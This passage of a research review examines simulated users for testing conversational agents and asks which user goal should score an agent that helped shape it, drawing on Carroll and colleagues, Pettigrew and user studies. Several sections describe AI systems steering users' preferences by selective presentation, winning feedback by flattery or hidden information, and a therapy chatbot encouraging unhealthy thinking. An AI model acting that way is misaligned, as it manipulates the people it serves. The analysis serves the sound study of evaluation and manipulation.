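Even with a state generated on each turn, the simulated users didn't fully behave like people. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations in a general chatbot dataset, compared with 30.2% for these simulated users. A simulator with no controls reached 32.3%, so Tennenholtz and colleagues' claim that this method resolves the distortions caused by labels is too strong.

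In another experiment, describing the agent to the simulated user helped the user adapt. With the terse matchmaker, real users wrote 11.7 words per message. A simulated user trained on labels from finished conversations wrote 25.4, while one with both a changing state and the agent's prompt wrote 11.8. But giving the user the agent's prompt makes it harder to compare agents fairly, because each agent meets a user with different information. If the prompt describes the agent as an expert and the agent gives poor advice, the user may respond to the description instead of the advice.

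### Choosing the user's move on each turn

In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the designer direct control of each turn. Their simulated user, UserIDA, receives one of six instructions: start a new task, amend the current one, supply information, correct the agent, set the agent's role or style, or accept the answer. The model then generates the content and wording. A designer could, for example, schedule an amendment for turn three and a new task for turn five.

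UserIDA made the requested kind of move 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for prompted GPT-4o and 62.3% for the best earlier dedicated simulator. Errors add up over a conversation, so UserIDA got every move right in only 58% of the longer tests, compared with 13% for the earlier simulator. The program that checked the moves agreed with human experts 88% of the time, but it had also labelled the training data and supplied part of the reward, so UserIDA's scores may be somewhat inflated.

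The instructions control the kind of move but not its content. "Amend" could mean changing the date, the venue or the colour of the flyer, so a designer who needs a particular revision must also specify the new value. A move can also be wrong for the situation, as when the schedule calls for a correction but the agent has made no mistake, and the user has to invent a complaint. Wang and colleagues found that a model could predict a real user's next kind of move 71% of the time. A designer could use such predictions to choose more natural moves, but the moves would then depend on the agent again.

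In the longer tests, every simulated user was given the same real conversation up to each turn, and its own messages were never fed back in. This keeps the comparison between simulators fair, because one strange message can't affect later turns. Comparing agents this way would mean giving them a conversation that contains another agent's answers, including some of that agent's successes and failures.

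## Which goal counts when the agent helped to form it

Suppose a designer has solved these problems, and the simulated parent reacts to every agent in the same believable way. An agent can now change the parent's goal by what it shows the parent, so the designer has to choose which goal to score. For example, at first the parent would rate a good flyer for the school fair 8 out of 10 and a good booklet 5. The agent shows the parent only attractive booklets. By the end the parent rates a flyer 4 and a booklet 9, and the agent delivers a booklet.

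| What the agent does | Rating by the initial goal | Rating by the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers a flyer without steering | 8 | 8 |
| Shows only booklets, then delivers one | 5 | 9 |

The agent that steered the parent wins if it is judged by the final ratings, but loses if it is judged by the initial ones. Steering here means changing what someone wants by controlling what they see, without giving them a good reason to change.

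The same ratings could result from good service. Suppose the fair has thirty stalls and a timetable, and the parent hasn't noticed that they won't fit on one page. The agent drafts a flyer, points out what is missing and then shows a booklet. The parent's rating again falls from 8 to 4 for the flyer and rises from 5 to 9 for the booklet, but this time the parent has learned something true about the job. An agent that delivered the cramped flyer without mentioning the problem would still score 8 by both goals, because the parent would never have learned of it.

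Some evidence suggests that a short conversation can change people's moral judgements as well as their minor preferences. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people who discussed moral questions with a chatbot became more lenient or stricter in their judgements, depending on the condition. The changes lasted at least two weeks and grew over that time.

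### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the ordinary decision process with the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change the person's state. The reward function from one state can also score actions taken in another, just as the parent's final ratings can be applied to the first draft.

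Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could reach. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. If he comes to believe them, he scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown the theories at 100.

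In another example, an AI trainer can urge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be bothered, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to urge her on even when she is tired. Diana's case has the same states, scores and effects of each action as Bob's, but many people would side with the original Bob and the energetic Diana. No formula that uses only this information can give both verdicts.

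One could object that the description leaves out how each person came to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. The objection seems right for the flyer, because the two stories differ in what the agent showed and explained, and a transcript would include this. But a score based only on the parent's ratings would not reflect the difference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift over time, likewise concludes that aligning an AI system with them requires understanding why they changed.

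*Who's in Charge?* (2026) attempts this for real conversations, using a language model to separate distorted values from legitimate development. Under its instructions, a change counts as distortion only if the user connects their regret or discomfort to the AI's influence. This avoids blaming the AI for every change of mind, but it misses users the AI has steered so well that they never regret it, such as the parent who is delighted with the booklet.

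### The initial goal

If the tester scores the agent against the parent's initial ratings, the agent gains nothing by making the parent like booklets. Those ratings also exist before the agent does anything, so they can serve as ground truth.

The drawback is that the agent can't get credit for teaching the parent anything that changes those ratings. The booklet for thirty stalls scores 5, the same as the one the parent was steered into. Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what its user wants at the outset and then encourages the unhealthy thinking that the user endorsed at that time.

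Scoring by the initial goal doesn't always stop an AI system from changing people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant scored by this ambition does best by motivating him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it −10 at every step, but the assistant still does best by encouraging him, because his original self would have wanted it to.

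### The final goal

The best reason to use the final goal is that people often judge better after they have seen what is possible. A satisfaction survey at the end of a conversation also measures success against that goal.

But judging an agent by the user's final goal gives it a strong incentive to steer the user. In Bob's case, the AI system would score better by turning him into a believer, even if it could act only once. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people compare finished responses. A model may win the comparison by flattering the person or hiding information from them.

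In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) examines the same kind of reasoning in people's own choices and argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is never enough to justify a decision. In one of his examples, a diner chooses between two menus, each of which starts with a pill. The first pill makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the diner is then served the sorbet. The second makes the diner hate both, though ice cream slightly less, and the diner is then served the ice cream. With either menu, the diner will end up preferring ice cream to sorbet, but the menu with sorbet is obviously better.

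If a test only records which format the parent prefers at the end, an agent could pass it by putting the parent off flyers, even if the parent didn't like the booklet much. Numerical ratings avoid this problem, but they can mislead when the parent's standards change. One of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel will raise her literary standards so far that she will wish she hadn't written it. Similarly, an agent that teaches the parent about good typography may be rated lower than one that teaches them nothing, even if its flyer is better.

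### The goal at each moment

A tester could instead score each draft by what the parent wanted when the draft appeared. This seems right when the goal changes for reasons outside the conversation, such as when the fair has to move to another date. Pettigrew finds the approach convincing for simple tastes. For example, someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, even if they want sorbet when they place the order on Monday.

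When the agent causes the change, however, it may get a higher total rating by causing it early. Suppose the parent rates one draft per turn, and seeing one booklet changes the parent's ratings. Flyers score 8 on every turn. Booklets score 5 on the first turn and 9 on each later turn. After four turns both approaches total 32 points, but after five turns the booklets lead by 41 to 40.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible goals and a change that can't be undone. An agent that maximises the total score and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average score after it would be higher than the best average available without it. Planning only one step ahead removes this incentive but can create others. For example, a system that optimises only for the next click may choose clickbait because it doesn't account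 for the later loss of trust.

Recommender systems trained on clicks use something close to this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Pettigrew objects that the standard makes changing one's values too easy to justify. His example is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. Conservation suits her present values fairly well. Police work would make her value conformity more, and would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If each moment is judged by the values she holds at that moment, she ought to join the police, however much her values would have to change for such a small gain.

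### The goal an informed user would hold

Under the fourth standard, the goal that counts is what the parent would want after seeing good examples of both formats and learning the printing costs and the number of stalls. This standard can distinguish the two stories, because the parent who saw only booklets would presumably return to something like 8 and 5, while the parent with thirty stalls would stay at 4 and 9.

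It is hard to find out what the informed parent would want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone has a single "true reward function". Even if one exists, they argue, to find it researchers would have to correct for every bias in people's answers or put people in a state of complete knowledge and calm that nobody ever reaches. For a flyer, a rough approximation might be good enough, since it is easy to show someone two samples and a price list.

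The standard also helps less when someone changes without learning anything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard informed preferences as a partial solution that works if people change because they learn or reason. If their values drift or they adopt a new way of life, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. A parent who grew fond of booklets after seeing ten of them has learned nothing that would settle the matter. Two equally well-informed parents might also want different things because they saw the samples in a different order.

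### Combining the earlier and later goals

Pettigrew's own answer is that a person should choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, using a weighted average of how much each self values the outcome. If the initial parent gets weight w and the final parent gets the rest, the booklet is worth

5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The flyer is worth 8 whatever the weights, because the parent who gets it never changes. The booklet is worth 7 with equal weights, and it beats the flyer only if the initial parent's weight is below a quarter.

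These calculations assume that a 9 means the same after the conversation as before it, which isn't obvious. People have some freedom in setting the weights. Pettigrew argues that they may give more weight to selves who share their values or to whom they feel psychologically close. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is hard to say how the weights should be set, and that a person is more than a collection of separate moments.

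*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies the idea to a government that influences its citizens' choices, a position closer to an AI agent's. Under Pettigrew's test, an influence is legitimate if the weighted average favours it both before and after the change. If the parent gives three quarters of the weight to their present self each time, the booklet is worth 6 before the conversation and 8 afterwards. The flyer is worth 8 both times, so the steering fails.

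The parent with thirty stalls has the same ratings, so a test based on these ratings would reject the useful lesson too. The test can avoid this because Pettigrew imagines asking people who have all the relevant evidence, as do Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose test he revises. With that evidence, the parent would have preferred the booklet from the start. The weighted average can therefore distinguish teaching from steering only if it includes the informed user's goal.

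A very strong final preference can also outweigh initial reluctance. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone values a life without children at 12 and a life as a parent at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, adopting is worth 38, so Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge this person to adopt. An agent that could create enough enthusiasm would pass in the same way. This is prevented in the flyer example only because the scale happens to stop at 10.

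Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, ParetoUD, which doesn't weight the goals. The AI system must do at least as well as if it had done nothing, judged by every goal the person could come to have. Among the options that pass, it must choose one for which no alternative is better by one goal without being worse by another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

In the parent's case, the result depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the parent would have typed a plain notice, rated 3 under both goals, the flyer and the booklet both pass, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The booklet passes even if the agent steered the parent into wanting it, because the ratings cover only the finished page, not how the parent came to like it. If the parent would have made a decent flyer alone, rated 6 under the initial goal and 3 under the final one,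 the booklet fails even if the parent came to want it through real learning.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including this rule and versions of the four above, and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Some may still suit a particular task better than others. The paper's examples are small, invented cases that show how each standard can fail, but not how often it would.

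Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable and often welcome, so the aim should be to govern it. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They go too far in saying that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, since doing nothing breaks it whenever another option is better by one goal and no worse by the rest. They would instead let an AI system improve a person's wellbeing only within limits on how it may change them. For example, the system mustn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person should still endorse what happened when they look back.

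The steered parent would endorse the booklet in hindsight, so a tester can't detect this kind of steering from that endorsement. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, but a tester would still need a way to recognise it.

### Why a fixed target avoids the problem

In most current simulators, the designer has already made this choice. Suppose the target is a flyer, and the simulated parent follows the rules that Kim and colleagues use for drafts. An agent can show this parent ten booklets without making it want one. At most, the booklets count as near misses and help the parent realise that it wants a flyer. An agent can't sway the shoppers in COSHOP either, because a target item fixes every preference they can form. Team accuracy also counts only that item as correct. Agents in these tests can uncover wishes but not create them. In effect, the designer treats the target as what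 an informed user would want, even where a real parent would have had no answer yet.

If the target is a booklet, on the other hand, showing only booklets works very well, and there is no penalty for leaving out the flyers. Doing this with a persuadable parent would be steering, but with this one it counts as helping the parent discover its goal. The agent doesn't know the target in advance, so it will usually do better by offering some variety. But the training gives it no reason to offer alternatives once it has guessed correctly.

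Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction and construct their wishes entirely in the conversation, which would give the agent more influence over those wishes. They add that their simulated user can seem to do the same, because it can't ask for anything specific until the agent has brought it up. However, the designer wrote all of the simulated user's possible wishes beforehand.

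Pettigrew draws a similar distinction between goals that people haven't set but would set in a particular way if asked, and goals that are still undetermined. He thinks a government may nudge people towards the first kind but shouldn't decide the second kind for them, because that would give it too much power over what its citizens want. His example doesn't quite fit the second kind, because the person in it would have chosen not to have children if asked, and the government nudges them the other way. The parent who is shown a fox in a party hat, by contrast, has no earlier answer for the agent to override.

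### What a simulator of construction would need

To model how preferences are constructed, the designer would have to give the parent initial preferences but no final goal. The parent might care about cost, want the fair to look friendly and have no opinion about booklets. A rule would then determine how each draft, comparison or explanation changes the parent's preferences, depending on the order in which the parent sees them. The same parent would have to be able to end up wanting different things with different agents, and sometimes to return to an earlier preference.

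The rule should come from evidence about people. Carroll and colleagues outline a way to learn what many people want in different cognitive states, and then use records of their behaviour to learn how they move between those states. This assumes that two people in the same state want the same things and tend to change in the same way. In the flyer example, researchers could randomly assign parents to see only flyers, only booklets or both, and ask them for ratings before and after. Without such data, a designer might let a language model decide when the parent is persuaded, but then the test would partly measure how easy that model is to persuade.

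A simulator would have one advantage over people, because researchers could restart the same simulated parent and let it talk to another agent or to none. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's goals would have developed if the AI system had done nothing. If the parent wanted a booklet in 90 of 100 runs after seeing only booklets, but in 30 of 100 after seeing both formats, researchers would know how much the selection mattered, but not in which runs the parent had ended up with the right goal.

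Ground truth has to be independent of the agent, so a goal that the agent helped to form can't serve as ground truth. The parent's initial goal is independent but may not cover the fox. The designer could define the right answer as whatever the parent wants after a fair presentation of all the options, but would have to decide what counts as fair. If every fair presentation led to the same preference, the designer could have written it down as a target, and the parent would be discovering a preference rather than forming one. If different fair presentations led to different preferences, the right answer would depend on which presentation the designer chose as the standard.

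Some details, such as the date, would still be either right or wrong. Researchers could also score how the agent behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of simply satisfying its user's preferences. It should admit what it doesn't know about the user, help them make an informed choice and leave room for their values to change without manipulating them. A scorer could check whether the agent showed the parent both formats, gave the correct printing costs and mentioned that thirty stalls wouldn't fit on one page.

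Such a check would separate the helpful agent from the one that steered, even though the parent rates both the same. But someone has to write the criteria, and people may disagree about them. An agent could also present every option fairly and still produce an ugly booklet, so the scorer would need a separate standard for the booklet itself.

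## How the simulated users compare with real people

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's goal state, so they test these designs indirectly. They compare how well agents do with people and with simulated users, ask people what they want before and after they see something, or label what people wrote in real conversations. Most of the experiments are small, and in several the participants had a fixed goal.

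### Shoppers who already own the product

Dai and colleagues recruited shoppers on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person named an item from their Amazon purchase history and then tried to get an agent to identify it. They tested three agents with 25 people each. For each item, they also built a simulated shopper with a concrete opening, and they ran the same agents with these simulated shoppers.

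Averaged over the three agents, the results with people and with simulated shoppers were very similar. The agents ranked the right product first in 40.9% of conversations with people and 42.0% with simulated shoppers. The average reward was 0.98 with people and 0.95 with simulated shoppers, and the conversations lasted 13.2 and 12.5 turns.

GPT-5.4 was more accurate with people (50.0%) than with simulated shoppers (36.5%), while the averages imply that Qwen3.5-9B was less accurate with people (about 29%) than with simulated shoppers (about 42%). These differences offset each other in the averages. With so few people, gaps in accuracy of this size could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's difference in reward is more than twice its standard error. The table compares the rewards with those from the experiment in which the researchers removed the update rule.

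| Agent | People | Simulated, with update rule | Simulated, without update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

The simulated shoppers make the agents look more alike than they are. The best and worst agents were 0.35 apart with people but only 0.10 apart with the simulated shoppers.

With the update rule, the simulated shopper comes closer to the human result for the two Qwen models, but for GPT-5.4 the shopper without the rule comes closer. Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rule is essential for simulating human behaviour. The people in this study had already bought the product, so they weren't discovering anything. If the rule makes a simulated shopper resemble them, it may do so only by making the shopper less informative. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce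 vague goals in people, so there is no human comparison for the abstract openings used for their main results.

People can be less informative than simulated users even when both have the same fixed goal. Zhou and colleagues gave 451 people the instructions for 165 customer-service tasks and asked them to play the customer. People's messages were short 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People also followed set instructions in *Lost in Simulation*, where the agent's success rate with American participants differed from its rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels. So a gap between people and simulated users isn't evidence that people's goals change. To test a simulator whose goal changes, researchers would also need to measure the gap when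 the goal is fixed.

Some simulated users seem to change their minds more than people do. Zhou and colleagues found a change of approach in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. These rates are rough because they come from matching words and phrases. One simulated customer wrote, "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead." A program searching transcripts for revisions might count this message as one, although the customer still wants the same thing.

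### People in the agent's place

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues put 50 people in the agent's role. Each person talked for up to 15 turns with a simulated shopper whose opening message was concrete, then ranked the 15 candidate products. Each shopper wanted one of five products, such as an antacid or a travel mug. People ranked the right product first 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model.

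The lead over GLM-5.1 is 11 points with a standard error of about 9, so it could be due to chance. The lead over the median model is more convincing. The paper's abstract also compares the 48% with the 22% to 32% that models averaged with abstract openings, even though the people had concrete openings.

People scored lowest on the paper's other measure, with an average reward of 0.64, while every model scored at least 0.70. Even if every conversation used all 15 turns, this means that when people didn't rank the target first, they placed it around eleventh on average, which is worse than a random order would have done. Perhaps they chose a favourite carefully and put little effort into ordering the rest of the list.

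The researchers then tested whether people had held better conversations or were just better at guessing. They gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to rank the products. The median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people themselves. The models could evidently work out the product once a person had gathered the information.

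The transcript swap replaces the whole conversation, so it can't show whether people asked better questions or just more of them. Both experiments also used a simulated shopper rather than a real one who was still unsure what to buy, and a person's way of asking may suit this simulator particularly well.

### Preferences people stated only with help

Saracay and colleagues come closer to testing whether preferences form during a conversation. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an agent's help. Of these, 28% described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. For each of ten features, including price, neckline and material, people could answer a question about the feature or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then had another chance to state a preference.

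No participant answered all ten questions without help, and 44% asked for both examples and an explanation at some point. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. For every feature except gender, some participants needed help and others didn't, which supports the decision to let a feature's type differ between shoppers.

The study is good evidence that people often want help before they say what they prefer, but weaker evidence that the help produced the preference. Offering examples invites people to look at them, and some who looked might have answered without them. A comparison group that was only asked the question again would show how many. The study also counted any non-blank answer as a preference, so the 85% and 75% may include some opinions that people would drop before checkout.

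The results are also consistent with both discovery and construction of preferences, since someone who asks for a roll neck after seeing one may have recognised an old taste or acquired a new one. If different pictures led people to different preferences, a target fixed in advance would model these shoppers poorly.

The study also doesn't confirm how often COSHOP's shoppers need each kind of help. About a quarter of the features that matter to a typical clothes shopper in the benchmark require an explanation, but the people in the study rarely asked for explanations, and mostly about a few features such as shoulder style. The simulated shopper also always forms a preference after one suitable example or explanation, whereas people still had none in 15% of cases after examples and 25% after explanations.

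### What a quarter of an hour of writing can show

Kim and colleagues tested their trained agent with 75 people, each of whom wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay on a topic from a list. They randomly assigned each person to untrained Qwen3-8B, the same model with a prompt encouraging exploration, or the version trained with the simulated user. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, and the task took about 15 minutes on average.

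With the trained model, 84% of participants rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. These percentages would fit three groups of 25. If so, they represent 21, 20 and 18 people, and the trained and untrained models differ by one person. Participants using the trained model took no longer than the others, and their times varied less. However, time is an imprecise measure here because participants had to continue for at least eight turns, even if they were satisfied sooner.

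The comments are more informative about goals. Some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". It may have helped them discover a wish they already had, or they may have adopted its suggestions as their own. Others found the options "overwhelming", a reaction that Kim and colleagues' simulated user never has.

The four genuine reversals among these 75 conversations (5.3%) support Kim and colleagues' assumption that users keep the preferences they discover, at least in short writing tasks. With so few conversations, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. The count would also miss anyone who gave up on an idea without saying so in the conversation.

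Results from a 15-minute writing task are much weaker evidence about longer work. Someone writing a poem for a researcher has no budget, no colleagues who object, and no chance to reread it the next morning. Nothing outside the task forces a change of plan, as happens when a parent planning a school fair has to move the date because someone else has taken the field.

If 5.3% of people reversed a preference in every quarter of an hour, about 83% would do so at least once in eight hours. The true figure could be much lower if people settle on a direction early, or higher if they reconsider once they see the consequences of their choices. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for days as they do work they care about, and ask them at intervals what they want.

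### Revisions and switches in real conversations

Records of ordinary use can show how often users change course, if the labels separate kinds of change. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations from 1,058 people, who worked on tasks of their own choosing for up to ten minutes each. The paper labels every user message by how it relates to earlier ones. The last column of the table leaves out opening requests.

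| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of later messages |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 25.2% | – |
| Extends or builds on the task | 57.0% | 76% |
| Completely new request | 12.5% | 17% |
| Retries or revises the task | 2.9% | 4% |
| Asks for a variation | 2.3% | 3% |

Switches are therefore fairly common in these conversations, but revisions are rare. In the main experiment by Tack and colleagues, at least a third of the messages after the first contained a revision, about eight times the rate here. A stress test may reasonably include more changes than ordinary use does, but its average score then doesn't estimate how often agents fail real users.

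The labels don't quite match the ways simulators model goals being revealed, formed or changed. A retry after a bad answer doesn't change the goal, while a message that changes one detail and adds another might count as an extension. The large category of extensions also includes both facts people already knew and wishes they had only just thought of.

Jin and colleagues collected participants' private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. In one conversation, a traveller noted that a checklist was too generic because it overlooked the conference they were going to, but in their next message they asked only for a more structured breakdown. Researchers could use such notes to estimate how many late requests people had in mind from the start, though people may not remember accurately when they first wanted something.

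Programming sessions are longer and have more at stake. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. A language model assigned each session to one type of user. "Mind changers", who change the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. One of them first wanted to hide a command, then decided to remove it.

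These figures probably understate how many sessions contain a change, because the label describes the user's dominant behaviour and the model had instructions not to read too much into one incident. They are also imprecise, since the model agreed with human judgement on only 69 of 100 test sessions, and errors at that rate could easily distort the count of such a rare type. Some changes of mind are missing from the dataset because the logging tool doesn't publish a session if the developer abandons all of the agent's work.

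Baumann and colleagues also report that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, but this doesn't measure how often users changed what they wanted. The figure includes complaints that the code doesn't work, and its "correction" category covers both mistakes by the agent and changed requirements. The labelling instructions also exclude messages such as "change the button color to blue", which may well revise an earlier choice.

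Another problem is that some messages logged as the user's come from another source. *RealSWE* (2026) found this in an earlier release of the same data, and kept only 718 opening requests from 5,851 sessions after filtering. *PersonaForge*, which draws on 16,000 sessions with agents, reports that users rarely give a complete specification at the start, and add constraints and revise their requests as the work proceeds. A quarter of those sessions come from SWE-chat, so this evidence is only partly independent.

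*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, based on comparing programmers' prompts with the intention they had stated. Only 31% to 47% of conversations in its three groups kept to that intention throughout, and the first departure usually came with the second prompt. But the paper defines an intention as a kind of activity, such as debugging or asking about the programming language, so a programmer who asks what the new code does has changed intention even though they still want the same program. The estimates range from about one session in twenty to more than half of conversations, largely because the researchers counted different things.

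### Simulated users trained on real conversations

A simulated user trained on real conversations might learn how goals change without anyone writing a rule. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM, the predecessor of UserLM-2.0, in this way. They started with 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise the user's aim in each one, and trained the model to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far.

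UserLM learned to put its request in its own words over several turns. Its messages shared 2.69% of their words with the GPT-4o summary it was given, close to the 1.68% for real users. This is evidence about how users reveal goals, but the training hides how goals form or change, because GPT-4o read the whole conversation before summarising it. If someone asked for a flyer and later thought of an email, the summary could present both as the original aim, and the simulated user would start with a plan that the person didn't have at the start.

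Naous and colleagues also reward UserLM for sticking to its aim. In one test, the agent says it doesn't know who sang a song and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. The simulated user passes if it declines. This helps keep an experiment on its intended task, but some people would take up the suggestion, and a simulator of users who form their preferences during the conversation would need to allow for that.

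Behavior learned from general chat may not carry over to other settings either. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM gave 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers, while people gave 2.6.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) directly models change during a conversation, using conversations between customers and businesses on a mobile app. Its simulated customer produces an "intent" score with every message, which can rise, fall or stay the same. The score measures how willing the customer is to commit, which here means leaving contact details. It doesn't describe what the customer wants, since someone may want the same car throughout and still lose interest in the dealer.

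This kind of movement is missing from COSHOP, where the shopper always picks one of the agent's recommendations, and general language models imitate it badly. Real customers left their details in 51.2% of the test conversations, which the researchers had selected so that the two outcomes were about equally common. Prompted general models left theirs in 5.8% to 79.7% of conversations. The larger TRACER model did so in 50.5%, and it made the same decision as the real customer in 79.2% of cases. Human judges who compared a conversation by this model with one by a real customer did no better than chance at picking the real one.

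Three people labelled 449 points in 200 conversations according to whether the customer's willingness should rise, fall or stay the same. TRACER's score matched their labels for 81% of the rises, 89% of the falls and 74% of the points with no change.

The training scores may carry some of the bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues found in labels taken from finished conversations. A language model assigned the scores after reading each conversation to the end, so its score for the third message may reflect a decision that the customer made only in the tenth.
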